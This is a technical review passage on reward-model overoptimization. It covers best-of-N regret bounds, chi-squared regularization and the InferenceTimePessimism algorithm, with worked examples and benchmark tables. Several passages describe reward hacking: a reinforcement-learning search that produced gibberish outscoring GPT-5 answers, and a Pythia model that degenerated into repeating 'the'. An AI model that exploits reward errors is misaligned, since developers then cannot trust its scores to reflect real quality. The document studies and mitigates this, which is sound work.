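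*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) got very different results with a stronger search, using reinforcement learning to train a model to produce nonsense that a reward model scores highly. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The nonsense averaged 43.8 in the more successful setting, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. All 800 nonsense responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random token sequences averaged −3.4 and none beat the GPT-5 answer, so random sampling would not have revealed the problem.

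This shows that a reward model can have very large errors on some inputs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues' scores don't establish whether the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, because that depends on how often the base policy produces such inputs. If the nonsense were as improbable as the best input in the earlier search, returning it 1% of the time instead of GPT-5-quality answers would add only 0.26 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

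Zhang, Li and colleagues report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. An operator can examine the errors directly on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. All wrong answers have the same true reward, so their scores differ only because of error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. A curve that keeps getting steeper suggests a light tail, and one that flattens out suggests a heavy tail, but only within the range of scores sampled.

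### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues stress that these are only one family of policies with very high proxy reward. They think that under a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case true reward could grow too.

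The results are less favorable for training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, because raising quality and exploiting rare errors then use the same limited divergence. In the Pareto example, with a limit of 1 nat and a threshold of 1,000,000, shifting the last hundredth of a nat to rare errors adds about 800 to the average score. Using the first hundredth of a nat to raise a true reward with a standard deviation of 1 adds at most 0.14.

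But training can only reinforce answers that it samples. If a run draws a million answers from the base policy, the chance that at least one has an error above 1,000,000 is one in a million. The chance for an error above 1,000 is 63%, and the policy for that threshold also raises the average score by 20, with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. Training is therefore very unlikely to find the most extreme policies at first, but it can find milder versions. The policy being sampled also changes during training, which is how Zhang, Huo and colleagues could find nonsense that random sampling never came near.

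A commenter on the post raised the related objection that if rare answers score high enough to change what the model learns, developers should easily spot them as outliers during training. The post had claimed that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching its behaviour, and its authors changed "impossible" to "difficult". They remain concerned about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect. The objection is strong for current systems, where developers can log every score. Watching a finished model is much less reliable. If 1 answer in 100,000 is bad, a reviewer who reads 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing one.

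Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in a small experiment. They treated a reward model's output as the true reward, added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a penalty that adjusted itself to keep KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later it just repeated the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Anyone reading this output would notice the problem, unlike the rare bad answers in the theorems. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

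Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a more realistic version with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They raised the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This makes the tail much heavier but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-N would have picked the same answers with either set of scores. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used a stronger reward model that they never used in training. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved away from the base policy, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. A penalty that weighs large density ratios more heavily prevented the collapse.

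## Regret of best-of-N when only the average error is known

The results on tails and rank curves require facts about the errors that an operator rarely has, such as how quickly they become rare at extreme scores or whether they depend on quality. An operator is more likely to know only that the errors are small. The resulting guarantee depends on whether every error is small or only the average one.

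### When every error is small

Suppose that no answer's score is off by more than δ in either direction. Let c be the answer that best-of-N returns and b the truly best of the N samples. Then

r\*(c) ≥ r̂(c) − δ ≥ r̂(b) − δ ≥ r\*(b) − 2δ.

The middle step holds because c has the highest score, and the other two use the limit on the errors. The returned answer is therefore within 2δ of the best one sampled, whatever N is. Extra samples can improve the best one but never make it worse, so they never lower the quality guaranteed for the returned answer.

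The factor of 2 is necessary. If δ is 0.1, an answer worth 0.50 and an answer worth 0.70 can both score 0.60.

In the earlier example with five answers, the first proxy's largest error was 0.10, so best-of-5 was guaranteed to choose an answer with a reward within 0.20 of the best. It chose the best one. The second proxy's largest error was 0.60, which gives a guarantee of 1.20. That is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With this proxy, best-of-5 chose an answer with a reward 0.40 below the best.

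### Average squared error

A limit on every error is hard to justify for a learned reward model. Developers fit the model to a sample of answers and check it on another sample, and both steps concern typical answers. Huang and colleagues therefore assume only a limit on the average squared error under the base policy:

ε² = E_ref[(r̂ − r\*)²].

Here E_ref is the average over the base policy's answers to one prompt, and ε is the typical size of an error.

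A small ε still allows large errors on rare answers. An answer with base probability p contributes p times its squared error to the average squared error, ε², so its error can be as large as ε/√p. With ε = 0.01, an answer that turns up once in 100 draws can be off by 0.1, and one that turns up once in 10,000 draws can be off by 1, the whole range of the reward. A reward model with ε = 0.01 is very accurate by ordinary standards, since one completely wrong score in 10,000 draws is enough to produce that ε even if all the other scores are exact.

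Training usually controls the average of ε² over many prompts, so ε can be much larger than average on a particular prompt. Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure, in which case their bounds are looser than necessary.

### From average error to error after selection

Selection changes which errors matter. Let w be an answer's density ratio under some selection rule. The average size of the error on selected answers is the base-policy average of w·|error|, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

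E_ref[w · |error|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[error²]) = √C_sel · ε.

C_sel is the rule's own coverage coefficient, which equals 1 plus the rule's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The two sides are equal when the error's size is proportional to w, so the worst case is a score whose errors are largest on the answers whose probability the rule raises most relative to the base policy.

Best-of-N never makes an answer more than N times as likely, so C_sel is at most N and the average error after selection is at most ε√N. Without ties, C_sel is exactly N²/(2N−1), which lowers the error bound to about ε√(N/2) for large N.

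The earlier example with 1% flawed answers comes close to the worst case. If the reward score overrates the flawed answers by 1 and its other errors are negligible, ε is 0.1. Best-of-64 returns a flawed answer 47% of the time, so the average error after selection is 0.47. The bound is 0.80 with C_sel = 64 and 0.57 with the exact coefficient.

The expected true reward of best-of-N can be at most ε(1 + √N) lower than that of a single random answer. Its expected proxy reward is at least as high as the random answer's, and the expected proxy and true rewards differ by at most ε for the random answer and ε√N for the selected one. For ε = 0.01 and N = 100, the bound is 0.11.

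### A floor for every rule

The usual aim is to match a comparison policy that does better than returning a random answer. The difficulty depends on that policy's coverage coefficient C, its average density ratio over the answers it returns. For example, a policy that always returns one of the truly best tenth of answers has a density ratio of 10 on each of them, so C = 10.

Some regret against such a policy is unavoidable. Suppose the base policy's answers fall into ten equally likely groups, and the proxy scores every answer 0.5. The true reward is 0.5 in nine groups and 0.532 in the tenth. The average squared error is 0.1 × 0.032², or about 0.0001, so ε is about 0.01. The comparison policy always returns an answer from the better group, but the operator cannot tell from the scores which group that is. For any selection rule, at least one of the ten groups supplies the returned answer no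 more than 10% of the time. If that group is the better one, the rule's regret is at least 0.9 × 0.032, or about 0.029, however many answers the operator samples.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For any selection algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a problem with average squared error at most ε² and a comparison policy with coverage at most C on which the regret is at least

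¼ · √(C·ε²).

Their proof also uses a proxy that gives every answer the same score. If the algorithm moves far from the base policy, they choose a true reward under which the base policy does better. If it stays close, they choose one under which a more distant comparison policy does better. The algorithm receives the same scores in both cases, so it has no basis for deciding how far to move.

Without the constant, the floor is √(C·ε²) = ε√C, which is 0.032 for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

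### The bound for best-of-N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N·ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward. The bound requires N to be at least a constant times C·log(R/ε). With R = 1 and without the constants and logarithms, it becomes

C/N + ε√N.

The C/N term is the regret from drawing too few samples to compete with the comparison policy. The ε√N term is the regret from selecting overrated answers, and it comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step.

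To derive the C/N part, Huang and colleagues imagine a procedure that tries to imitate the comparison policy using the same N samples. It goes through them in order and accepts each with probability equal to the comparison policy's density ratio divided by a cap M, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds M. The imitation is imperfect for two reasons:

- The procedure returns answers with ratios above M too rarely. Since the ratio averages C over the comparison policy's answers, at most a share C/M of them can have a ratio above M.
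- The procedure may accept nothing. The probability of this is roughly e^(−N/M).

Setting M below N by a logarithmic factor makes both problems small and gives the C/N part. Best-of-N picks the highest score in the same set of samples, so its proxy reward is at least as high as that of the answer the imitation accepts. The remaining regret comes from the reward error on the two selected answers. The imitation and the comparison policy appear only in the proof, so best-of-N can be run without either.

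For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the simplified bound is:

| N | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/N | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ε√N | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The two parts are equal when N = (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 here, and each is then

(C·ε²)^(1/3) = 0.1.

This is about three times the floor of 0.032. The exact minimum of the sum is 0.19, at an N of about 160. The sum is fairly flat near its minimum, so tripling N from 100 to 300 barely changes it. Including the logarithm would move the balance point to about 280, and the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these figures show how the bound scales and aren't recommended settings.

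A better reward model lowers both the floor and the bound for best-of-N, but it lowers the floor faster:

| ε | Floor, ε√C | Best-of-N, (C·ε²)^(1/3) | Balancing N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.022 | 464 |

Developers have to cut the average squared error to a quarter of its value to halve the floor, and to an eighth to halve the best-of-N rate. Choosing N well also requires knowing C and ε, and Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

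### Why best-of-N cannot do better in general

Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N does this badly, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

One of their examples shows the growth with √N using only three answers. For N = 100, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it looks like this:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
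| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.978 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1 |

The average squared error is exactly 0.0001. Best-of-100 has a 39% chance of drawing the overrated answer at least once, and returns it whenever it does, so its regret relative to always returning the best answer is 0.039.

For N = 10,000, the same construction gives the overrated answer a base probability of 1 in 20,000 and a true reward of 0. The average squared error is still 0.0001, but best-of-10,000 loses 0.39. Best-of-100 would lose only 0.005 on this problem.

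Small N fails when part of the comparison policy's reward comes from very rare answers. Huang and colleagues give answer i (i = 1, 2, 3, ...) a base probability of 3/4^i. The comparison policy returns answer i with probability 1/2^i, up to some cutoff. Each successive answer is half as likely under the comparison policy but has twice the density ratio, so each adds 1/3 to C. With a cutoff at 27, C is only 10, although the largest density ratio is 134 million.

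Now suppose that answers numbered above k are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The comparison policy returns an answer worth 1 with probability 1/2^k, while a single draw from the base policy produces one with probability 1/4^k. With N = 2^(k−1) draws, the probability of getting at least one such answer is at most half the comparison policy's probability. Every rule that returns one of its samples therefore has regret of at least 1/(4N), even if the score is perfect.

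Up to constants and logarithms, no choice of N guarantees a regret below ε^(2/3). If N is below about ε^(−2/3), a problem with valuable rare answers can cause regret of about 1/N, which is at least ε^(2/3). If N is larger, a problem with a rare overrated answer can cause regret of about ε√N, which is also at least ε^(2/3). The lower bound for all algorithms is smaller, proportional to ε.

The theorem confirms the exponent of ε but not the full dependence on C, because it uses comparison policies whose coverage grows at most logarithmically. The bad problem may also differ for each N. An operator who knows only C and ε can't choose an N with a better guarantee, but one who can measure true reward on a given task may well find an N that does better on it.

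This happens because N sets both the number of samples and how strongly the method selects for high reward scores. Inference-time pessimism, an algorithm that separates the two, matches the lower bound on regret up to a constant factor.

### Uniform coverage and right-or-wrong answers

Best-of-N does much better if the comparison policy avoids very rare answers. The uniform coverage coefficient C_∞ is the comparison policy's largest density ratio, and C is the average ratio over its answers, so C_∞ is never smaller than C. In the numbered example, C_∞ is 134 million and C is 10.

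When N is at least C_∞, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

R · e^(−N/C_∞) + √(N·ε²).

The imitation in the proof can now use a cap of M = C_∞, which no density ratio exceeds. It then fails only if it accepts nothing, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with N, so a much smaller N is enough. For C_∞ = 10 and ε = 0.01, N = 46 makes the exponential part 0.01 and the error part 0.07. In general, an N of about C_∞·log(R/ε) gives a regret of about ε·√C_∞, apart from a logarithmic factor. This nearly matches the floor if C_∞ is close to C.

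Tasks with right-or-wrong answers fit this case. The natural comparison policy returns only right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy. If a share p of the base policy's answers are right, each right answer becomes 1/p times as likely as under the base policy, so the average and the largest ratio are both 1/p. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why inference-time pessimism was often not significantly better than best-of-N in their tests, whose main comparisons all used such tasks.

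They expect the two coefficients to differ under finer grading, such as marking the proof as well as the final answer. The proof marks would have to allow partial credit, because grading each proof only as valid or invalid would again give every acceptable answer the same ratio.

Uniform coverage doesn't make a large N safe, because the bound still contains ε√N. If the base policy is right 80% of the time, C_∞ is 1.25, and with ε = 0.01 the formula recommends only about six samples. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-8,192 on GSM8K. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base policy's accuracy:

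| Base policy | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than a single sample for all four base policies. The other three reward models still improved accuracy at this N, which the worst-case theory does not guarantee. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so very hard selection would find a right answer even though many individual scores were inaccurate. Average squared error counts all of those inaccuracies, including the ones that don't lead to a wrong selection.

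### A bound that does not grow with N

Aminian and colleagues give a bound for best-of-N that falls as N grows, which only appears to contradict the √N result. They measure both rewards by rank, so a proxy that orders all answers correctly has no error.

Let C_true be 1 divided by the base probability of the truly best answers, and let C_proxy be 1 divided by the base probability of the top-scored answers. With δ now the largest error in rank, the regret against always returning a truly best answer is at most

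δ·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2·√(½·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N)).

Only the last part depends on N, and it shrinks to zero as N grows. The rest depends on the largest error on any single answer, which can be close to 1 even when the average error is tiny. The bound therefore doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who allow large errors on rare answers. An appendix comparing the two papers mistakenly attributes the worst-case error to Huang and colleagues' bound.

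If the worst error is known, the one-line argument at the start gives a stronger bound for large N. Its limit is 2δ, whereas this bound approaches δ·(√C_proxy + √C_true), which is never less than 2δ. For δ = 0.05 and both coefficients equal to 20, the limits are 0.10 and 0.45. Long answers make the difference far larger. If the top-scored answer has a base probability of one in a billion, √C_proxy is over 30,000.

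For soft best-of-N, Aminian and colleagues replace the worst squared error by a "tilted" error,

T_β = β · log E_ref[exp(error²/β)].

With a large β, which means mild selection, this is close to the average squared error. As β shrinks to zero it rises to the worst squared error, δ². The regret bound has √T_β in place of δ, plus an extra β·log C_true for selecting less hard. With unlimited samples, soft best-of-N has the better bound if some β satisfies

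β · log C_true ≤ (δ − √T_β) · (√C_proxy + √C_true).

Milder selection helps only if the loss it causes is smaller than the saving from a smaller error term. This is most likely when the worst error is much larger than the typical one.

Aminian and colleagues illustrate the condition with rewards of 0 or 1, coefficients of 20, N = 256 and a proxy that is wrong for 5% of answers. Their formulas bound regret at 9.3 for best-of-N and 5.2 for soft best-of-N with β = 0.53. Regret can't exceed 1 in this example, so neither bound is informative, and comparing them does not show which rule performs better.

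The worst-case error also comes from an avoidable step. The proof first obtains the average squared error and then replaces it by the tilted error, which is larger. Without this replacement, the bound for best-of-N becomes

ε·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2·√(½·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N)),

with ε measured in ranks. This version agrees with Huang and colleagues' three-answer example. There the overrated answer has a base probability of 1/(2N), so C_proxy is 2N and the bound contains ε√(2N). For a fixed problem the harm levels off once best-of-N nearly always returns the top-scored answers, but for every N there is a problem in which it has not yet levelled off. Without the replacement, the bound for soft best-of-N is the same plus β·log C_true, so it would never be the better one.

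A more convincing argument for soft best-of-N is that its density ratio is at most e^(1/β) for scores between 0 and 1, however large N is. The Cauchy–Schwarz step then limits the average error after selection to ε·e^(1/(2β)). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.5, this limit is 0.027 at any N, while the limit for best-of-N, ε√N, passes 0.027 at N = 8. But limiting the density ratio also weakens selection. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N with β = 0.5 reaches an average score of only 0.66, however many samples it draws.

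Aminian and colleagues also prove lower bounds on regret. For best-of-N, theirs is

γ·(1 − 1/C_true)^N − min(1, N·δ),

where γ is the gap in true reward between the best answers and the next best. Larger errors make this bound smaller, so it can't show that errors do harm. It mainly describes the chance of never drawing a best answer.

### A strong and a weak reward model

Aminian and colleagues compared the two rules on prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. The base policy was the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and N went up to 256. For each prompt, they used 256 sampled answers to convert reward scores to ranks. They used GPT-4o's ratings of how harmless the selected answers were as the true reward.

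With ArmoRM as a strong proxy, the normalized harmlessness scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. With the 7-billion-parameter Beaver reward model as a weak proxy, they stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52. With the weak proxy, best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline. A third reward model, with 13 billion parameters but weaker than ArmoRM on this task, showed the same pattern.

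The experiment supports the qualitative prediction that milder selection helps when the score is poor. It is weaker evidence that an operator could get this benefit in practice, because Aminian and colleagues tried a grid of β values but did not test a way to choose one in advance. The instructions they printed for GPT-4o are also inconsistent, with ratings defined as 0, 1 and 2 but requested as 1, 2 or 3. With the weak proxy, the best and worst results differed by only about 0.04, so even the best β could gain far less than switching to the stronger reward model.

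## Chi-squared penalties and inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues built their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, around a penalty on the chi-squared divergence so that they could set the number of samples and the strength of selection separately.

### Why the penalty uses chi-squared divergence

Let C_π be the coverage coefficient of a policy π. As the Cauchy–Schwarz step showed, the error on the answers that π returns averages at most ε√C_π. Therefore

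true reward of π ≥ E_π[r̂] − ε√C_π.

With ε = 0.01, a policy's true reward may be up to 0.03 below its proxy reward if C_π = 10, and up to 0.32 below if C_π = 1,000.

A cautious operator would choose the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward. The square root makes this awkward to optimize, but for every β above zero,

ε√C_π ≤ (β/2)·C_π + ε²/(2β),

because the right side minus the left side is ½(√(β·C_π) − ε/√β)², which is never negative. The last term is the same for all policies, so the operator can maximize

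E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·C_π.

Pessimism here means setting the penalty as if the errors did as much harm as ε allows, because the operator doesn't know which scores are wrong. Penalizing C_π is the same as penalizing the chi-squared divergence, since the two differ by 1.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, introduced this use of the penalty for training language models. They point out that the chi-squared divergence, unlike the KL divergence, measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the base policy's answers carries over to another policy's answers.

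### The best policy under the penalty

Let w be the density ratio of an answer. The expected proxy reward is the base-policy average of w·r̂, and C_π is the base-policy average of w². The task is therefore to maximize the base-policy average of

w·r̂ − (β/2)·w²,

where the weights w can't be negative and must average 1.

Subtracting λ·w from this expression, for any fixed number λ, lowers the average by exactly λ for every policy, because the weights average 1. It doesn't change which policy is best, but it allows us to choose the weight of each answer separately. For an answer with score r̂, the expression w·(r̂ − λ) − (β/2)·w² is a downward parabola in w with its peak at (r̂ − λ)/β. If the peak is at a negative weight, the best allowed weight is zero. The solution is

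w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the weights average 1. Raising λ lowers the weights, so only one value of λ works.

The policy never returns answers that score below λ. Above λ, an answer's weight rises linearly with its score, and more steeply when β is smaller.

Suppose four equally likely answers have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If all four have positive weights, λ is the average score minus β. With β = 0.5, λ is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, which is below every score, so all four weights are positive. The weights are 0.1, 0.5, 1.3 and 2.1, and dividing them by 4 gives the probabilities.

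For β = 0.2, the same calculation gives λ = 0.25, which is above the two lowest scores, so at least those two answers drop out. With only the top two answers, λ is (0.25·0.6 + 0.25·1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.4, and the weights are 1 and 3.

| β | λ | Probabilities of the four answers | Expected proxy reward | C_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.025, 0.125, 0.325, 0.525 | 0.745 | 1.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
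| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 4 |

At β = 0.1 and below, the policy returns only the top answer.

If scores lie between 0 and R, no answer can have a weight above 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy. The bound holds because max(0, x) is at least x, so the average weight is at least (average score − λ)/β. The average weight is 1, so λ is at least the average score minus β. Since scores are never negative, λ is at least −β, and the largest possible weight is (R + β)/β, or 1 + R/β.

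### The 1% of flawed answers again

The earlier example had 50% ordinary wrong answers, 49% right ones and 1% flawed ones with the highest score, and best-of-N peaked at 93% accuracy. The chi-squared penalty also uses the sizes of the scores, so suppose they are 0 for ordinary wrong answers, 0.9 for right ones and 1 for flawed ones. Then ε is 0.12, and a policy that returns only right answers has C = 1/0.49, or about 2. The best policy under the penalty returns:

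| β | Right | Flawed | Ordinary wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 1.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With β = 0.1, the policy gives right and flawed answers similar weights, 1.98 and 2.98, because their scores are similar, so flawed answers remain rare. With a tiny β, the 0.1 difference in their scores is enough to exclude every right answer. The penalty protects against flawed answers only if β is large enough relative to the errors in the score.

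### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

The policy above depends on λ, which is determined by all the answers the base policy could generate. InferenceTimePessimism estimates λ from samples, then uses rejection sampling to draw from the resulting policy.

1. **Find the normalizer.** Draw N answers, score them, and find the value λ̂ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ̂)/β) average 1 over the sample. The algorithm sorts the scores and drops the lowest ones in turn until λ̂ lies below all the remaining scores, as in the four-answer example. This takes time proportional to N·log N.
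2. **Accept or reject.** Set M = (R − λ̂)/β, the largest weight any answer could have. Draw up to N new answers and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first accepted answer.
3. **Fall back.** If the algorithm accepts none of the N answers, return one more draw from the base policy.

With the four scores above and β = 0.2, M is 3. The algorithm never accepts an answer that scores 0 or 0.2, has a one-in-three chance of accepting one that scores 0.6, and always accepts one that scores 1. Among accepted answers, 25% score 0.6 and 75% score 1, as intended.

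The weights average 1, so each draw has a 1/M chance of acceptance and the algorithm needs M draws on average. The chance that it rejects all N draws is (1 − 1/M)^N. With M = 3 and N = 20, that is about 3 in 10,000.

The estimate λ̂ doesn't have to be precise. The proof holds as long as the resulting weights average between ½ and 3/2 under the base policy, because rejection sampling normalizes them.

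Huang and colleagues changed two details in their experiments. They used the same N samples for the normalizer and for rejection sampling, and they fell back on best-of-N instead of a base-policy draw.

### The regret bound

The main part of the proof concerns the ideal policy π_β, for which λ is exact. Let π\* be a comparison policy with coverage C. Three inequalities are enough:

- The true reward of π\* is at most its proxy reward plus ε√C.
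- Because π_β is the best policy under the penalty, the proxy reward of π\* minus (β/2)·C is at most the proxy reward of π_β minus (β/2) times its own coverage coefficient.
- The proxy reward of π_β minus that same penalty is at most its true reward plus ε²/(2β).

Adding them up, the coverage coefficient of π_β cancels out, leaving

regret ≤ ε√C + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β).

The middle term is the loss from selecting too gently to match π\*, and the last term is the loss from selecting overrated answers. Setting β = ε/√C makes these two terms equal and the bound 2ε√C. The lower bound for every rule is ¼·ε√C, so the ideal policy with this β is within a factor of eight of it.

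For the algorithm itself, Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with slightly larger constants. It requires N to be at least a constant times

(R/β) · log(R/(β·ε)).

With the best β, their constants give a regret of at most 2.75·ε√C + 2ε.

For C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the best β is 0.0032. The bound is 0.063 for the ideal policy and 0.107 for the algorithm. The average number of draws before acceptance is at most about 320, but the constants in the proof require more than 200,000 samples. These constants show how the required number of samples scales and are not a practical recommendation.

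Choosing β slightly wrong does little harm. In this example, an error of about three times in either direction raises the bound from its ideal value of 0.063 to 0.087, and an error of 30 times raises it to 0.53. An operator who knows ε but not C can set β = ε, which gives a bound of ε(√C + C/2 + ½) for every comparison policy at once. This bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C, so it is much weaker against policies that return rare answers.

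The bound concerns average true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that chi-squared-regularized best-of-N can do much worse than a simple top-fraction rule on win rate, which is how often one rule's answer beats another's.

### The number of samples

The better guarantee takes more computation. With the best β, the number of samples grows roughly as √C·R/ε, which is about 3,200 when C = 10, ε = 0.001 and R = 1. Best-of-N at its balancing point uses about 460.

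Huang and colleagues also prove that part of this sampling is unavoidable. For any N up to about 1/ε, there is a problem on which every algorithm that uses at most N samples has regret of at least about 1/N, ignoring logarithms, even if it sees the score and base probability of every answer it samples. The problem uses the earlier construction with a series of ever rarer and more valuable answers, which a small sample is likely to miss. Reducing regret to about ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε samples, and the number of samples InferenceTimePessimism uses depends on ε in the same way. The theorem doesn't settle how the number of samples must depend on C, because C grows only logarithmically in the construction.

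### What "does not degrade with N" means

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, once N is large enough, the same regret bound holds for their algorithm at every larger N, unlike the bound for best-of-N. This guarantee is narrower than their description of the algorithm as "scaling-monotonic", with performance that does not degrade with N.

The theorem guarantees a minimum level of performance, but extra samples may not help and may even do harm. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues say that performance may fall as N grows if it starts above that level, but will never drop below it.

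The example with flawed answers shows how large such a fall can be. With β = 0.1, the regret bound of 0.35 guarantees the ideal policy at least 65% accuracy. Its actual accuracy is 97%, and the algorithm approaches this value as N grows. With β = 0.0005, the ideal policy returns only flawed answers. At N = 6, the version of the algorithm used in the experiments would still have 93% accuracy, because it makes the same choices as best-of-6, but its accuracy falls to zero as N grows. The theorem still holds, but its bound is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1 because ε²/(2β) is about 15.

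The guarantee therefore depends on choosing β well. But once the operator has tuned β for accuracy, they can set N as high as the computing budget allows.

### Why a KL penalty falls short

With a KL penalty, an answer's weight is proportional to exp(r̂/β), so a rare answer with a high score can get a very large weight. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. Half of the others are worth 0.5 and half 0.4, and their scores are exact. Then ε is 0.01, and a policy that returns only answers worth 0.5 has a C of about 2.

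With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy returns the worthless answer 80% of the time. A larger β prevents this but weakens the policy's preference for answers worth 0.5 over those worth 0.4. The best compromise is a β of about 0.12, where the policy returns the worthless answer 1% of the time and an answer worth 0.4 about 30% of the time. Its regret is then 0.034, compared with 0.05 for a random pick.

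The chi-squared policy with β = ε/√C = 0.007 never returns an answer worth 0.4 and returns the worthless one 0.7% of the time. Its regret is 0.004. It can use a much smaller β because its weights grow linearly with the reward score instead of exponentially.

The gap widens as the score improves. If the worthless answer has a base probability of one in a million, ε falls to 0.001:

| ε | Regret, best KL penalty | Regret, chi-squared penalty with β = ε/√C |
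|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.0036 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.0004 |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues first give a simple example in which the base policy returns a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time and, with probability 1/(2n), returns a worthless answer that scores 1. If β is at most 1/(2·log n), the KL-penalized policy returns the worthless answer at least about as often as the safe one. A somewhat larger β would fix this, but they use a more elaborate construction to show that KL regularization can miss the ε√C rate for every β.

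Applying a KL penalty by rejection sampling can also take far more draws than a chi-squared penalty. The number of draws depends on the largest density ratio, which can be as high as about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty but is at most 1 + R/β under a chi-squared penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. For β = 0.007, they are about 10⁶¹ and 142.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed a training method, χ²-Preference Optimization, that changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β·log w as the reward of an answer, up to a constant, while the new method uses β·(w + log w). When w is large, the w term dominates the logarithm, and the weight grows only in proportion to the reward. The logarithm keeps every weight above zero, which the method's derivation requires. InferenceTimePessimism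 needs no training and uses the chi-squared penalty alone, so it can set weights to zero.

### Results on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N on three sets of questions with right-or-wrong answers: GSM8K, 512 problems from the harder MATH dataset, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each question from each base policy and averaged the results over 50 random subsets.

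The table sets the earlier GSM8K results for best-of-8,192 beside those for pessimism with the same budget and the best β, again as percentage changes from the base policy's accuracy. The number for best-of-N comes first in each cell:

| Base policy | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / +0.3 | +1.2 / +1.3 | +5.7 / +5.4 | +5.9 / +4.8 |
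| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / +5.2 | +11.5 / +14.4 | +27.4 / +27.5 | +30.5 / +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / +4.2 | +22.5 / +25.4 | +58.3 / +57.3 | +63.7 / +53.2 |

Pessimism helps most with the weakest reward model, and the two methods mostly have similar scores with the stronger ones. The standard errors are about 1 point for the Phi models and 2 points for Mistral-7B, so many of the small differences may be noise.

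The other tasks show a similar pattern. Across all 11 combinations of task and base policy, pessimism was ahead in 10 and tied in one with OASST, but behind in 7 with ArmoRM. The MMLU and MATH results are noisier, with standard errors of roughly 3 to 12 points.

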